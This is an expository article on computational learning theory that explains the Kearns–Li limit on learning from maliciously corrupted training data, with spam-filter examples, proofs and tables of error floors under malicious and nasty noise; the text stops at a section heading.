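# Learning from partly manipulated data: the Kearns–Li limit and how separate data sources get past it

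## What it means to learn when some examples are manipulated

Learning from partly manipulated data means building a prediction rule from examples when someone hostile has chosen some of them. The problem belongs to computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. It comes up wherever people who build models take training data from people they don't control, such as users who press a "report spam" button.

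The central result in this area is a limit that Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, full version 1993). When an adversary controls a fixed share of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error below a certain level, however many examples it receives. What this limit means depends on what counts as success when the data are clean and on exactly what the adversary may do.

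The running example is a company that trains a spam filter on 100,000 messages, each labeled "spam" or "legitimate". The messages arrive in a single stream, with no record of who supplied which, and an adversary has manipulated 10% of them.

### Success on clean data

Suppose first that nobody has manipulated the messages. An *example* is a message together with its label. A rule called the *target* fixes the correct label of every possible message, and the learner tries to recover this unknown rule. The learner outputs a *hypothesis*, which is also a labelling rule. Most hypotheses here are deterministic, so they always give the same message the same label, but a randomised hypothesis may choose a label at random. The *error* of a hypothesis, written ε, is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, unmanipulated message from the same mail.

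Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) supplied the standard of success that the field still uses, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner is given a tolerated error ε and a tolerated failure probability δ, both small, and must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains why both allowances are necessary. A sample of reasonable size will miss some very rare kinds of message, so the learner cannot expect to find a perfect rule. The sample may also, by bad luck, be unrepresentative of the mail it was drawn from, so the learner cannot be certain of finding even an approximately correct rule. The learner must meet this standard for every possible distribution of messages, without knowing which one it faces.

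The learner knows a class of candidate rules. The filter looks for 100 particular words, and each candidate is a list of some of them that marks a message as spam if it contains at least one word on the list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, and we assume that one of them is the target. Real spam doesn't follow such a rule exactly, but the assumption makes the clean case as favourable as possible, so any error that remains later must come from the manipulation.

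The obvious way to choose among the candidates is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): take the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. On clean data the target disagrees with none, so ERM returns a rule that fits every example. Why should such a rule also do well on new mail? Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give a short proof. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and hence with all of m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule at all fits the whole sample is below |H|·e^(−εm). This falls to δ once

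m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

For the word lists, with δ at 1%, the bracket comes to about 74. A clean sample of 100,000 messages therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.074%, and a clean sample of a million lowers that limit to 0.0074%. The limit keeps falling as the sample grows because each new example is another chance to expose a bad rule.

Counting the rules in a class does not help when the class is infinite. For example, a filter might multiply the number of times each word occurs by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold, and the weights can take infinitely many values. Learning theory measures the richness of such a class by its *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size d of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For the word lists, d is 100. If each of 100 messages contains a different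 one of the words and none of the others, a rule can mark any subset of the messages as spam by listing the words in that subset. No set of 101 messages can be labelled in every possible way, because that would require 2¹⁰¹ different rules, more than the class contains. The weighted filter has infinitely many settings but a VC dimension of only 101. Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that a quantity that depends mainly on the VC dimension replaces ln |H| in the sample-size formulas. Clean data can push the guaranteed error towards zero for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

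### Labels that flip at random

Data can also be wrong by accident. Angluin and Laird studied a source that draws each message from the true distribution and then, with probability η and independently of everything else, reports the wrong label. An annotator who accidentally mislabels one message in ten would behave roughly like this.

A single wrong label may leave no list that fits the whole sample, so a learner that insists on a perfect fit fails at once. ERM survives. A hypothesis with true error e disagrees with a reported label in two cases: it is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or it is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Together these make

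η + (1 − 2η)e.

At a flip rate of 10%, the target disagrees with 10% of the labels, a filter with an error of 5% disagrees with 14%, and a filter with an error of 20% disagrees with 26%. The flips raise all three rates and narrow the gaps between them, but they don't change their order, which is all that ERM uses.

Because of the squeeze, the learner needs more data. A sufficient sample size is now 2·ln(2|H|/δ) divided by ε²(1 − 2η)². With 10% of labels flipped, 100,000 messages guarantee the word-list filter an error of at most 4.8%, and ten million messages lower this to 0.48%. (Diochnos also reports sharper bounds, in which the sample grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².) With 40% flipped, the learner needs sixteen times as many messages as at 10% for the same guarantee. With enough messages, it can still reach any accuracy if the flip rate is below one half. At one half, the labels are random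 and carry no information.

Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Efficient learning is often still possible, however. Kearns showed in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998) that practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable from clean data can still be learned efficiently at flip rates approaching one half. The notable exception was the class of parity functions, which test whether an odd number of chosen bits are switched on.

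### Valiant's malicious adversary

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, had already considered a much worse case. Each time the learner asks for an example, it gets an honest one with probability 1 − η, meaning a message from the real mail with its correct label. With probability η, an adversary supplies the example and can choose anything: a real message with the wrong label, a message that nobody would ever send, or the same message as last time. This is *malicious noise*, and η is the *manipulation rate*. At a rate of 10%, the adversary supplies about 10,000 of the company's 100,000 messages, usually within 200 either way.

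In Kearns and Li's model, this adversary has unlimited computing power. It knows the target, the distribution of the real mail and the learning algorithm's internal state whenever the adversary chooses an example. It cannot choose which honest examples its own will replace. In the basic version, it also cannot foresee later honest examples or the learner's future coin flips, but Kearns and Li remark that their results hold without that restriction.

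These are extravagant powers for a spammer. Kearns and Li's reason for granting them was consistency: PAC learning assumes nothing about the distribution of honest data, and it would be odd to demand that much generality and then assume that the bad data come in some convenient form. A guarantee against the strongest adversary also covers all the weaker ones. An impossibility proof does not transfer so easily, and one should ask how much of its power the adversary in the proof really uses. (Rather little, as it turns out.)

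Most of the damage comes from the adversary's ability to write the message as well as the label. Suppose that 5% of the real mail consists of legitimate messages that contain the word "invoice" and no word on the target list. The company's sample holds about 5,000 of these messages. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, about 4,500 of them have the right label and 500 have the wrong one. Adding "invoice" to the target list would create about 4,000 more disagreements with the labels, so ERM leaves the word off.

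A malicious adversary at the same rate can write 10,000 messages that contain "invoice" and none of the other 99 words, and label them all as spam. Every list without "invoice" then disagrees with at least 10,000 examples, while the target list with "invoice" added disagrees only with the honest invoice messages, of which there are about 4,500. ERM therefore returns a filter that throws away legitimate invoices, and its error is at least 5%. Training on ten million messages doesn't improve the filter, because the two counts grow in proportion, to a million and 450,000.

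An adversary that can change only labels could not do this. It could mislabel only the invoice messages randomly selected for it to corrupt, again about 500. Diochnos proves more generally that if a random process picks the examples and the adversary can choose only their labels, learning with ERM is statistically no harder than under random label flips.

Under *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace, up to a share of about η. It can therefore remove honest invoice messages as well as add false ones. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that learning is at least as hard under nasty noise as under malicious noise at the same rate.

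All of these are ways of manipulating the training data. A spammer who writes "inv0ice" to slip past a finished filter changes the filter's input but not the filter. Researchers call this evasion, and they call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Kearns and Li's result does not apply to evasion, because in their setting the mail that arrives after training is honest and the error counts only mistakes on honest mail. Researchers use the word "poisoning" in different ways. Diochnos reserves it for attacks in which the adversary has a budget and selects its targets, and uses "noise" when a random process decides where corruption can occur. By these definitions, malicious noise is noise, and nasty noise is closer to poisoning.

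### The limit in words

Valiant found learning algorithms that tolerate a small rate of malicious noise, and suspected that learning might be feasible only when the rate is very low. Kearns and Li confirmed this. As they summarize it, a learner can reach 90% accuracy only if less than about 10% of its examples are bad. So if a tenth of the spam filter's messages are manipulated, no learner can guarantee an error below roughly 10%. The proof in the next section gives the exact figure. The *error floor* is the lowest error that any learner can guarantee at a given manipulation rate, even with unlimited data. It applies to every algorithm, whatever its computing power and whatever form its hypotheses take, and to nearly every class of rules. Diochnos's version of the theorem requires only that the class contain two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another.

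A learner can still learn from manipulated data, but it cannot drive its error towards zero while the manipulated share stays constant. Blanc and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing time, a learner can learn any class of finite VC dimension to an error of order η, under both malicious and nasty noise, by searching for the rule that agrees with the most examples. Kearns and Li showed that, for finite classes, a hypothesis that nearly minimises disagreements on a large enough sample will very probably have an error below ε, provided that the manipulation rate is less than a quarter of ε. The factor of four is pessimistic, and at a manipulation rate of 10% it guarantees only an error of about 40%, but the achievable error still shrinks in proportion to the manipulation rate. If the company can cut the manipulated share from 10% to 1%, both the lower limit on the error and the guaranteed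 upper limit fall about tenfold.

The floor is also a worst-case bound. An adversary who attacks through invoices can do only as much harm as there are legitimate invoices in the mail. If these made up 0.1% of messages, the same attack would lower the filter's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A particular filter on particular mail may well do better than the floor, but the company has no guarantee that it will.

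The floor depends on the manipulated share of the data. If the adversary can write only 10,000 messages and the company goes on to collect ten million honest ones, the share drops to about 0.1% and the floor drops with it. More data helps only when the honest part grows faster than the manipulated part. It would not help if the adversary ran the accounts behind one in every ten spam reports, because both parts would then grow at the same rate.

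## Why more data does not help: the proof

The invoice attack defeated ERM because ERM counts disagreements and the adversary sent more invoices than anyone else. Another learner might do better, for example by giving less weight to every word whose labels conflict. To prove a limit for all learners, Kearns and Li needed an attack that leaves no evidence in the data about which of two targets is true. Diochnos gives a compact version of their proof in which all the examples arrive in one stream, as the company's messages do.

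### Two targets, one dataset

Suppose the company's mail contains only two kinds of message. The common kind, v, contains "lottery" and none of the filter's other 99 words. The rare kind, u, contains "invoice" and none of the others, and makes up a share ε of the mail. Suppose the learner already knows that the target is one of two lists. List A contains only "lottery", and list B contains "lottery" and "invoice". Then v is spam under both lists, but u is legitimate under list A and spam under list B. A filter that mislabels u has an error of at least ε.

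The adversary follows a single rule. Whenever it gets to supply an example, it sends u with the wrong label, which is "spam" if the target is list A and "legitimate" if the target is list B. The learner can then receive three kinds of example, with these probabilities:

| Example | Target is list A | Target is list B |
|---|---|---|
| v, labelled "spam" | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| u, labelled "legitimate" | (1 − η)ε (honest) | η (manipulated) |
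| u, labelled "spam" | η (manipulated) | (1 − η)ε (honest) |

The two columns are the same when η = (1 − η)ε, that is, when the adversary sends u exactly as often as the honest mail does. Solving this for η and for ε gives

η = ε/(1 + ε) and ε = η/(1 − η).

At a manipulation rate of 10%, ε is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. About 90,000 of the company's 100,000 messages are honest, and a ninth of those, 10,000, are invoice messages with the right label. The adversary adds 10,000 invoice messages with the wrong label. The other 80,000 messages all contain "lottery" and are labeled "spam", as both lists predict, so they don't help the learner choose between the lists. The invoice messages don't help either, because 10,000 of them support each list and the learner can't tell which 10,000 are honest.

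The learner must still output a filter. Let p be the probability that the filter it outputs after training on such data marks u as spam. The data have the same distribution whichever list is the target, so p is the same in both cases. The learner fails with probability p if list A is the target and with probability 1 − p if list B is. One of these is at least one half, so no learner can guarantee an error below one ninth with a failure probability δ under one half.

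The proof replaces the rough figure of 10% with an exact one. At a manipulation rate of 10%, a deterministic filter risks an error of 11.1%, because it can guess wrong about invoices, which make up one ninth of the mail, even though it labels the rest correctly. A company that wants an error below 10% must keep the manipulated share below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

A randomised filter can flip a coin for each invoice message and so halve the risk, and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that half of η/(1 − η) is the best that randomisation can achieve. (Servedio states the limit on the manipulation rate as 2ε/(1 + 2ε) instead of ε/(1 + ε), which is the figure that covers randomised hypotheses too.)

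The proof needs two rules that agree on some messages. If the class contains only a rule and its exact opposite, every honest message counts against one of them. A learner that knows most of its examples are honest can then pick the right rule with near certainty, even if 40% of the data are manipulated. The adversary in the proof succeeds only because the two rules agree on most of the honest messages.

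### What the learner might try

A larger sample does not help. With ten million messages, the learner would have about a million labels on each side. The two counts would rarely be equal, and a gap of a thousand or two would be ordinary. But at any sample size, the gap is as likely to favour the wrong label as the right one.

Just below the limit, more data does help. Suppose the adversary controls 9.9% of the examples and the mail is the same as before. A sample of 100,000 messages now contains about 10,011 right labels for u and 9,900 wrong ones. The difference of 111 is smaller than the typical chance fluctuation of about 141, so the learner will often be misled. In ten million messages, the expected difference is about 11,100 and the typical fluctuation about 1,400, so the majority label is almost certainly right. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies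 for learning in the presence of noise* that any learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between the manipulation rate and the limit ε/(1 + ε). This number grows without bound as Δ shrinks to zero, and at the limit no sample is large enough.

More computing power doesn't help either. Every possible sample S has the same probability under list A as under list B. A learner that began with even odds between the lists would therefore still have even odds after seeing S, even if it had unlimited time to calculate both probabilities exactly.

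Replacing word lists with a richer class of hypotheses, such as large neural networks, would not help the company. A network would still have to label u using the same 20,000 conflicting labels. The richer class adds new ways to label messages, but no information about which of the two labels is correct.

Nor does it help to know more about the attack. One could tell the learner the manipulation rate, the exact make-up of the mail and even the rule that the adversary follows. All of these are the same under both lists, apart from what "the wrong label" means, and that is exactly what the learner is trying to find out. Accepting more risk doesn't help much either. On clean data, a company that tolerates a larger failure probability needs fewer examples. Here the company that would be content with 60% confidence faces the same limit as the one that insists on 99%. Kearns, in *The Computational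 Complexity of Machine Learning*, a book based on his doctoral dissertation, notes that the theorem does not depend on the choice of δ. (Strictly, δ must be below one half, because a learner that picks a list by tossing a coin succeeds half the time.)

Any error that an adversary can force at one manipulation rate, it can also force at every higher rate, because it can behave honestly on some of its turns. Suppose the rate is 20% and the adversary still uses every turn to mislabel u. The sample then holds 20,000 wrong labels for u and only about 8,900 right ones, so a learner that knew the adversary's rule would take the minority label. The adversary can prevent this by tossing a coin on each turn and, on heads, sending a random message from the real mail with the correct label. It now sends about 10,000 wrong labels, and the other 90,000 messages look exactly like honest mail. The learner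 then faces the same problem as at 10%.

### The original proof, with two streams

In Kearns and Li's paper, the learner chooses whether to request a spam message or a legitimate one, and receives a random message of that kind. Real spam and real legitimate mail have separate distributions, and the hypothesis must have an error below ε on each. For a share η of the requests of each kind, the adversary instead sends any message it likes. Sending a legitimate message in answer to a request for spam has the same effect as a wrong label.

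Their proof uses two targets and four messages. Let list C contain "lottery" and "invoice", and let list D contain "lottery" and "refund". Each of the four messages contains at most one of the filter's words:

| Message | List C | List D | Chance on a request for spam, if C is the target | Chance on a request for spam, if D is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u: "invoice" | spam | legitimate | (1 − η)ε | η |
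| v: "lottery" | spam | spam | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| w: "refund" | legitimate | spam | η | (1 − η)ε |
| x: no listed word | legitimate | legitimate | 0 | 0 |

Kearns and Li call a class *distinct* if it contains two rules such that each accepts an input the other rejects, both accept a third input, and both reject a fourth. All the classes in their paper are distinct.

If list C is the target, a share ε of the real spam is invoice messages and the rest is lottery messages. The adversary answers its share of the spam requests with refund messages, which are really legitimate. If list D is the target, the invoice and refund messages swap roles. The last two columns of the table are identical when η = ε/(1 + ε), the same rate as before. If this rate is 10%, for example, 100,000 requests for spam would return about 80,000 lottery messages, 10,000 invoices and 10,000 refunds, whichever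 list is the target.

Requesting legitimate mail does not help either. Under list C, the real legitimate mail consists mostly of x, with a share ε of refund messages, and the adversary adds invoices. Under list D, the invoices are real and the adversary adds the refund messages. Invoices and refunds therefore appear equally often in both streams, and the learner knows that exactly one of the two words marks spam but cannot tell which.

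Unlike in the one-stream version, the mail itself differs between the two cases. Refund messages are part of the real legitimate mail in one case and part of the real spam in the other. The learner cannot use this difference because its examples come only from what Kearns and Li call the *induced distribution*, which results from both the real distribution and the adversary's behaviour.

Their *method of induced distributions* turns this into a general recipe. The prover chooses two or more targets and gives each a distribution of real data under which the other targets would have an error of at least ε. The prover then designs an adversary for each target so that all the induced distributions coincide. Any learner must then guess the target, and it remains only to calculate the manipulation rate the adversaries need. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody,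 2017) mentions two later uses. Robert Sloan applied the method to adversaries that can falsify only labels, and Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz applied it to nasty noise.

### When the learner sees only one kind of example

A company may have an archive of legitimate mail but no collection of spam. If every message in the archive is legitimate, a filter can still do well with enough mail by listing the words that never occur there. Several of the first PAC algorithms worked this way, learning from only positive or only negative examples. Because Kearns and Li kept the two streams of examples separate, they could study what happens to such learners when some of their examples are manipulated. They found that these learners tolerate a much smaller fraction of manipulated examples than ε/(1 + ε).

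Their main case is the *monomial*, a rule that accepts an input only if it meets every yes-or-no condition in a set. "Legitimate if it contains none of the words on the list" is such a rule, so learning a word list from legitimate mail alone means learning a monomial from positive examples.

Suppose the target list contains exactly one of the filter's 100 words, so there are 100 possible targets. Of the real legitimate mail, 90.1% contains none of the 100 words. The other 9.9% contains one harmless word per message, divided equally among the 99 harmless words. Every real spam message contains the listed word and none of the other 99. The adversary controls 0.1% of the examples, and each time it adds a message with the listed word to the stream of legitimate mail.

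Out of 100,000 examples, about 90,000 contain none of the words. Each of the 99 harmless words occurs in about 100 honest messages, and the listed word occurs in about 100 manipulated ones. All 100 words therefore look equally common to the learner, and any of them could be the one that marks spam. If its filter allows the spam word, all the spam gets through. If the filter blocks all 100 words to be safe, it also blocks 9.9% of the legitimate mail. A hundred manipulated messages in 100,000 thus do about as much harm as 9,000 could do to a learner that sees both kinds of mail.

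A single request for spam would almost certainly have solved the problem, because 99.9% of such requests return a message with the listed word. The adversary succeeds with so few messages because the learner cannot make that request.

The general theorem covers classes that Kearns and Li call *positive t-splittable*. Such a class contains t rules c₁, …, cₜ and there are t inputs u₁, …, uₜ such that each rule rejects the input with its own number and accepts all the others. All the rules also accept one further input v. When cⱼ is the target, the real positive examples are v, with probability 1 − ε, and the t − 1 inputs that cⱼ accepts, with probability ε/(t − 1) each. The real negative examples are all uⱼ, and the adversary also sends uⱼ on every turn. The t induced distributions coincide when

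η = (1 − η) · ε/(t − 1),

so the manipulation rate that a positive-only learner can tolerate is below ε/(t − 1).

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner reaches an error below ε on both kinds of input. Whenever it succeeds, it must accept at least one of the t − 1 inputs that the target accepts, because rejecting them all would give it an error of ε. It therefore accepts some particular input uₖ with probability at least (1 − δ)/(t − 1). Now let cₖ be the target. The data look the same, so the learner still accepts uₖ with at least that probability, and whenever it does, it misclassifies every negative example. If δ is below 1/t, the probability of this failure exceeds the permitted δ, which is a contradiction.

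For monomials over n conditions, t is n. This follows from considering only the monomials with a single condition, with uᵢ as the input that fails condition i and meets all the others. A positive-only learner of monomials can therefore tolerate only a rate below ε/(n − 1), which is about 0.1% with 100 words and a target error of 10%. The bound has the right order of magnitude, because Valiant's 1985 algorithm for monomials tolerates a rate proportional to ε/n. In general, t is at least roughly the VC dimension, so the limit for learners that see only one kind of example gets lower as the class gets richer, while the limit of ε/(1 + ε) does not depend on richness.

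The condition on δ matters here in a way that it did not with two targets, because a learner can gamble, for example by letting through ten of the 100 words, chosen at random. With 90% probability, the word that marks spam is not among them, and the filter then meets its target on both kinds of mail with a slightly lower error. But the gain is small, because the filter still throws away 8.9% of the legitimate mail.

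This attack requires no malice, because the adversary only puts real spam into the legitimate stream. A clerk who misfiled one spam message for every 999 legitimate ones would have the same effect. Kearns and Li point out that the bound therefore also holds when labels go wrong at random. They add a weaker limit for nearly every class. Under random mislabelling, a learner that sees only one kind of example and knows only an upper bound on the noise rate cannot tolerate a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. Angluin and Laird showed that for a learner that sees both kinds, random errors at any rate below one half only increase the amount of data required.

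### What the proof takes for granted

Much of the power that malicious noise gives the adversary is unnecessary. In the one-stream proof at exactly 10%, the adversary sends the same message with the same label every time. It doesn't inspect the learner, look at the honest examples or compute anything. It needs to know only the correct label of one message, so a spammer with a single template could do it. At higher rates, it would also need to send convincing honest mail on some of its turns.

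The adversary does need to lie about the labels, though. Mahloujifar and colleagues studied an adversary that controls randomly chosen examples, as under malicious noise, but must label them correctly. They proved that learning then remains possible at any manipulation rate η below 100%, essentially whenever it is possible on clean data. For a finite class, this is because the target still fits every example, while a rule with an error above ε fits each one with probability at most 1 − (1 − η)ε, compared with 1 − ε on clean data. The adversary can slow learning by repeating uninformative examples, but it cannot remove the honest ones, so the learner needs only 1/(1 − η) times as many examples, which is 11% more at a manipulation rate of 10%.

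An adversary that sees the examples before choosing which to replace can remove every example of one kind. If invoice messages make up slightly less than 10% of the mail, it can replace them all with correctly labelled lottery messages, and the learner will have no examples showing how to label an invoice. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that learning can fail in this setting even when every label is correct. Correct labels are enough if the adversary must commit to each replacement before seeing the example. The proof therefore needs wrong labels unless the adversary gains some other power, such as choosing which examples to replace.

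The proof also relies on a particular distribution of mail. The adversary cannot influence what honest people write, but a PAC guarantee must hold for every distribution, so one inconvenient distribution is enough for the proof. The example is less artificial than it looks, although Diochnos calls such distributions pathological and real mail certainly contains more than two kinds of message. The lottery messages could be any mix of mail on which the two lists agree. The filter registers only which of its 100 words occur, so it receives the same input from thousands of different emails that mention an invoice and contain none of the other words. The attack requires that classifying about a ninth of the mail depend on a question that the rest of the mail does not help to answer.

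Blanc objects to lower bounds of this kind because they depend on a single "heavy" input that occurs many times in the training data. When no input is heavy, a deterministic hypothesis can do about as well as a randomised one, so the guarantee improves by a factor of two. The guaranteed error still grows with the share of manipulated data.

The last assumption is that the examples carry no mark of where they came from. Suppose instead that the 100,000 messages came from ten accounts with 10,000 messages each, that the company kept track of which account sent which message, and that the adversary ran one of the accounts. There would still be 10,000 invoices labelled one way and 10,000 labelled the other. But nine of the accounts would each have sent about 1,100 invoices, all with the same label, and the tenth would have sent 10,000 with the opposite label. If the company shuffled the messages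 into a single stream without recording the accounts, it would lose this nine-to-one majority and see only an even split of invoice labels. With the accounts recorded, and if the honest accounts receive similar mail, the adversary would have to control half of the accounts to create a tie between them.

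## Working out the lowest error that can be guaranteed

The 11.1% floor applies to malicious noise at a rate of 10% and to filters that always give the same message the same label. It changes if the adversary has other powers or if the filter can use randomness to choose labels. In the table below, Blanc settled the values for randomised filters in April 2026, while most of those for deterministic filters are much older.

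| What the adversary may do | Hypothesis | Floor | At η = 1% | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | deterministic | η/(1 − η) | 1.01% | 11.1% |
| Malicious noise | randomised | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 0.51% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise | deterministic | 2η | 2% | 20% |
| Nasty noise | randomised | 3η/2 | 1.5% | 15% |
| Nasty noise, but the learner knows the input distribution | randomised | η | 1% | 10% |
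| Change only labels, on examples it picks | deterministic | 2η | 2% | 20% |
| Change only labels, on examples it picks | randomised | η | 1% | 10% |
| Add examples, all correctly labelled | either | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each value is the worst case over all possible mail, assuming unlimited data. A randomised filter can always keep its error rate to at most 50% by tossing a coin for every message.

### Tossing a coin for each invoice

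In the attack of the previous section, invoices make up one ninth of the real mail, and the company receives 10,000 labels calling invoices spam and 10,000 calling them not spam. Suppose its filter marks each invoice as spam with probability q, independently of the others. Its error is q/9 if list A is the target and (1 − q)/9 if list B is. A deterministic filter has q = 0 or q = 1, so one of the two errors is one ninth. With q = ½, both are one eighteenth, or 5.6%.

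No other choice of q guarantees a lower error, because the two errors always add up to one ninth, so the larger is at least one eighteenth. Letting q depend on the data does not help, because the data look the same under both lists. For any manipulation rate η, the same calculation gives a lowest guaranteed error of half of η/(1 − η).

If the company tosses a single coin after training and then blocks all invoices or none, its error is either 0 or 11.1%, which also averages 5.6%. But PAC learning requires a small error with high probability, and this filter has an even chance of the large one. Tossing a coin for each message gives the same average error without that risk, though the filter can then treat two identical invoices differently.

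Blanc points out that one can also read a randomised hypothesis as a set of probabilities, as in a weather forecast. A filter that gives an invoice a 50% chance of being spam describes the evidence better than one that must label it either spam or not spam.

### A remark that does not survive the coin

Kearns and Li defined error for deterministic hypotheses and then extended the definition to randomized ones. They wrote that "all of the results presented here hold under these generalized definitions," but a small example shows that this is wrong for their main theorem.

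Suppose that, in their setting with two streams, lists C and D are the only candidates and only the four kinds of message from the earlier table occur. The adversary controls 10% of the answers in each stream. With enough data, the learner can identify the target by checking the answers to requests for spam. If more than 10% are invoices, the adversary cannot have supplied them all, so some are real spam and list C is the target. If more than 10% are refund messages, list D is the target. The same test works on the legitimate stream with invoices and refund messages swapped.

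If neither word appears in more than 10% of the messages in either stream, the messages containing each word make up at most a ninth of that stream's honest mail. The learner then labels every invoice and refund message by coin toss and labels the other two kinds as both lists do. Its error is at most 5.6% on both spam and legitimate mail, whichever list is the target. Under Kearns and Li's theorem, no guarantee below 11.1% would be possible.

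Their proof assumes that a hypothesis that disagrees with the target on one of the four messages has an error of at least ε, but one that disagrees only half the time has an error of ε/2. Doubling the share of the rare messages to 2ε repairs the proof but raises the limit on the manipulation rate to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), the figure that Servedio gives. For a target error of 10%, the limit rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

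The remark is much closer to true for learners that see only one kind of example. A randomised filter for such a learner could let each of the 100 suspect words through 5% of the time. It would then pass 5% of the spam and block about 9.4% of the legitimate mail, which also meets a target of 10% on each. But a filter that stops more than 90% of the spam must let each word through less than 10% of the time, so it saves less than a tenth of the legitimate mail that contains a suspect word. Raising the share of legitimate mail with a suspect word from ε to ε/(1 − ε) therefore restores the contradiction. At a target error of 10%, the limit on the manipulation rate rises by only about a ninth.

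### What the adversary gains by choosing the examples

Under malicious noise, the adversary can add wrong labels for invoices but can hardly reduce the number of right ones, because most of the messages it happens to replace are lottery messages. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced nasty noise, under which each replacement can remove a right label and add a wrong one, narrowing the gap between the numbers of right and wrong labels by two.

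Suppose that invoices make up 20% of the real mail. A clean sample of 100,000 messages then contains 20,000 correctly labelled invoices, and the adversary relabels half of them. The company receives 10,000 invoices labelled "spam", 10,000 labelled "legitimate" and 80,000 lottery messages. A deterministic filter that guesses the wrong label for invoices has an error of 20%, or 2η in general.

This is exactly the dataset that the company received under malicious noise, but the mail it was drawn from had 11.1% invoices in that case and has 20% here. The company can't tell the two cases apart from the counts alone, so to work out the lowest error it can guarantee, it must find out how the adversary was able to change the data.

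Apart from sampling error, ERM's error is at most these two values. The target disagrees with at most the 10,000 manipulated examples, and ERM picks a rule with the fewest disagreements, so its rule is wrong on at most 10,000 of the 90,000 honest examples. Under malicious noise, those 90,000 are a fair sample of the real mail, and the error is at most one ninth. Under nasty noise, the adversary chose which 10,000 messages to remove, and the rule may be wrong on all of them too. That makes at most 20,000 mistakes in a clean sample of 100,000, an error of one fifth. Bshouty and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed to reach an error ε above 2η is polynomial in 1/(ε − 2η) and the usual parameters.

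Blanc and colleagues generalised this count by showing how to turn a learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. The first term covers the honest examples that remain, and the second covers the removed ones. When η is 10%, a τ of 11.1% gives an error of about 20%, and a τ of 5.6% gives about 15%.

### Why the coin saves less under nasty noise

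Labelling each invoice by a coin flip would cut the error in this attack from 20% to 10%. For more than twenty years, the known bounds on the error of randomised filters under nasty noise were therefore η from below, also due to Bshouty and colleagues, and 2η from above. Blanc proved that the lowest error that can be guaranteed is 3η/2, halfway between them. The proof requires an attack that makes the filter mislabel all of the removed messages, not just half.

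Suppose that every message contains exactly one of the filter's 100 words and that the target list may be any subset of those words. In a clean sample of 100,000 messages, about 10,000 contain "refund", 9,175 contain "invoice" and each of the other 98 words occurs in about 825. The adversary replaces all the refund messages with 825 messages containing "refund" and 9,175 containing "invoice", all with the wrong label.

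The learner now receives about 18,350 invoice messages with evenly split labels, and about 825 messages for each of 99 other words, with consistent labels for each word. The labels for one of these words, "refund", are false, and that word accounts for a tenth of all real mail. Nothing in the sample distinguishes it from the other 98. Guessing at random for all 99 words would misclassify about half of their messages, so the best the learner can do is follow the labels and get every refund message wrong. Random guessing on invoices adds 4.6 percentage points, which brings the total error to 14.6%. This total approaches 15% as the number of words grows.

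The adversary in Blanc's proof moves a share η of the probability in the distribution from which the examples come, without looking at the sample. It is weaker than an adversary under nasty noise.

A learner that knows the distribution of real mail could detect this attack, although that knowledge was useless against the attack in the previous section. If it expects 10,000 refund messages and finds 825, it can tell that the adversary has tampered with the refund messages. If it then tosses a coin for refund messages as well as for invoices, its error is half of 19.2%, or 9.6%. Blanc proved that a randomised learner that knows the input distribution can always reduce its error to about η. Knowing the distribution does not help a deterministic learner in the worst case, because the 20% attack uses the same mail under both lists.

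A sample of unlabelled messages can replace a full description of the mail if the adversary has not tampered with it, although it has to be somewhat larger than the labelled sample. A company may well have such a sample, because unlabelled mail is easy to collect. How to reach η in reasonable computing time is still an open question, even for a learner that has a fast method for ERM.

Limits on computing time can also widen the difference between the two adversaries. When a learner must cope with every distribution, Blanc and colleagues' conversion keeps an efficient learner efficient, and the error grows by only about 1% beyond the formula. But they also showed that the difference can be much larger when the distribution is known. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography rests), they constructed, for any number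 r, a class that an efficient algorithm can learn well under malicious noise at some rate η. Under nasty noise at the rate η/r, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on that class. The floors in the table don't include this effect, because they allow unlimited computing time.

The gap shrinks for learners that ignore contradictions, meaning their output stays the same if someone adds the same message twice with opposite labels. If such a learner works efficiently under malicious noise on a known distribution, Blanc and colleagues can convert it into one that tolerates nasty noise at just under half the rate.

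### When the adversary changes only labels

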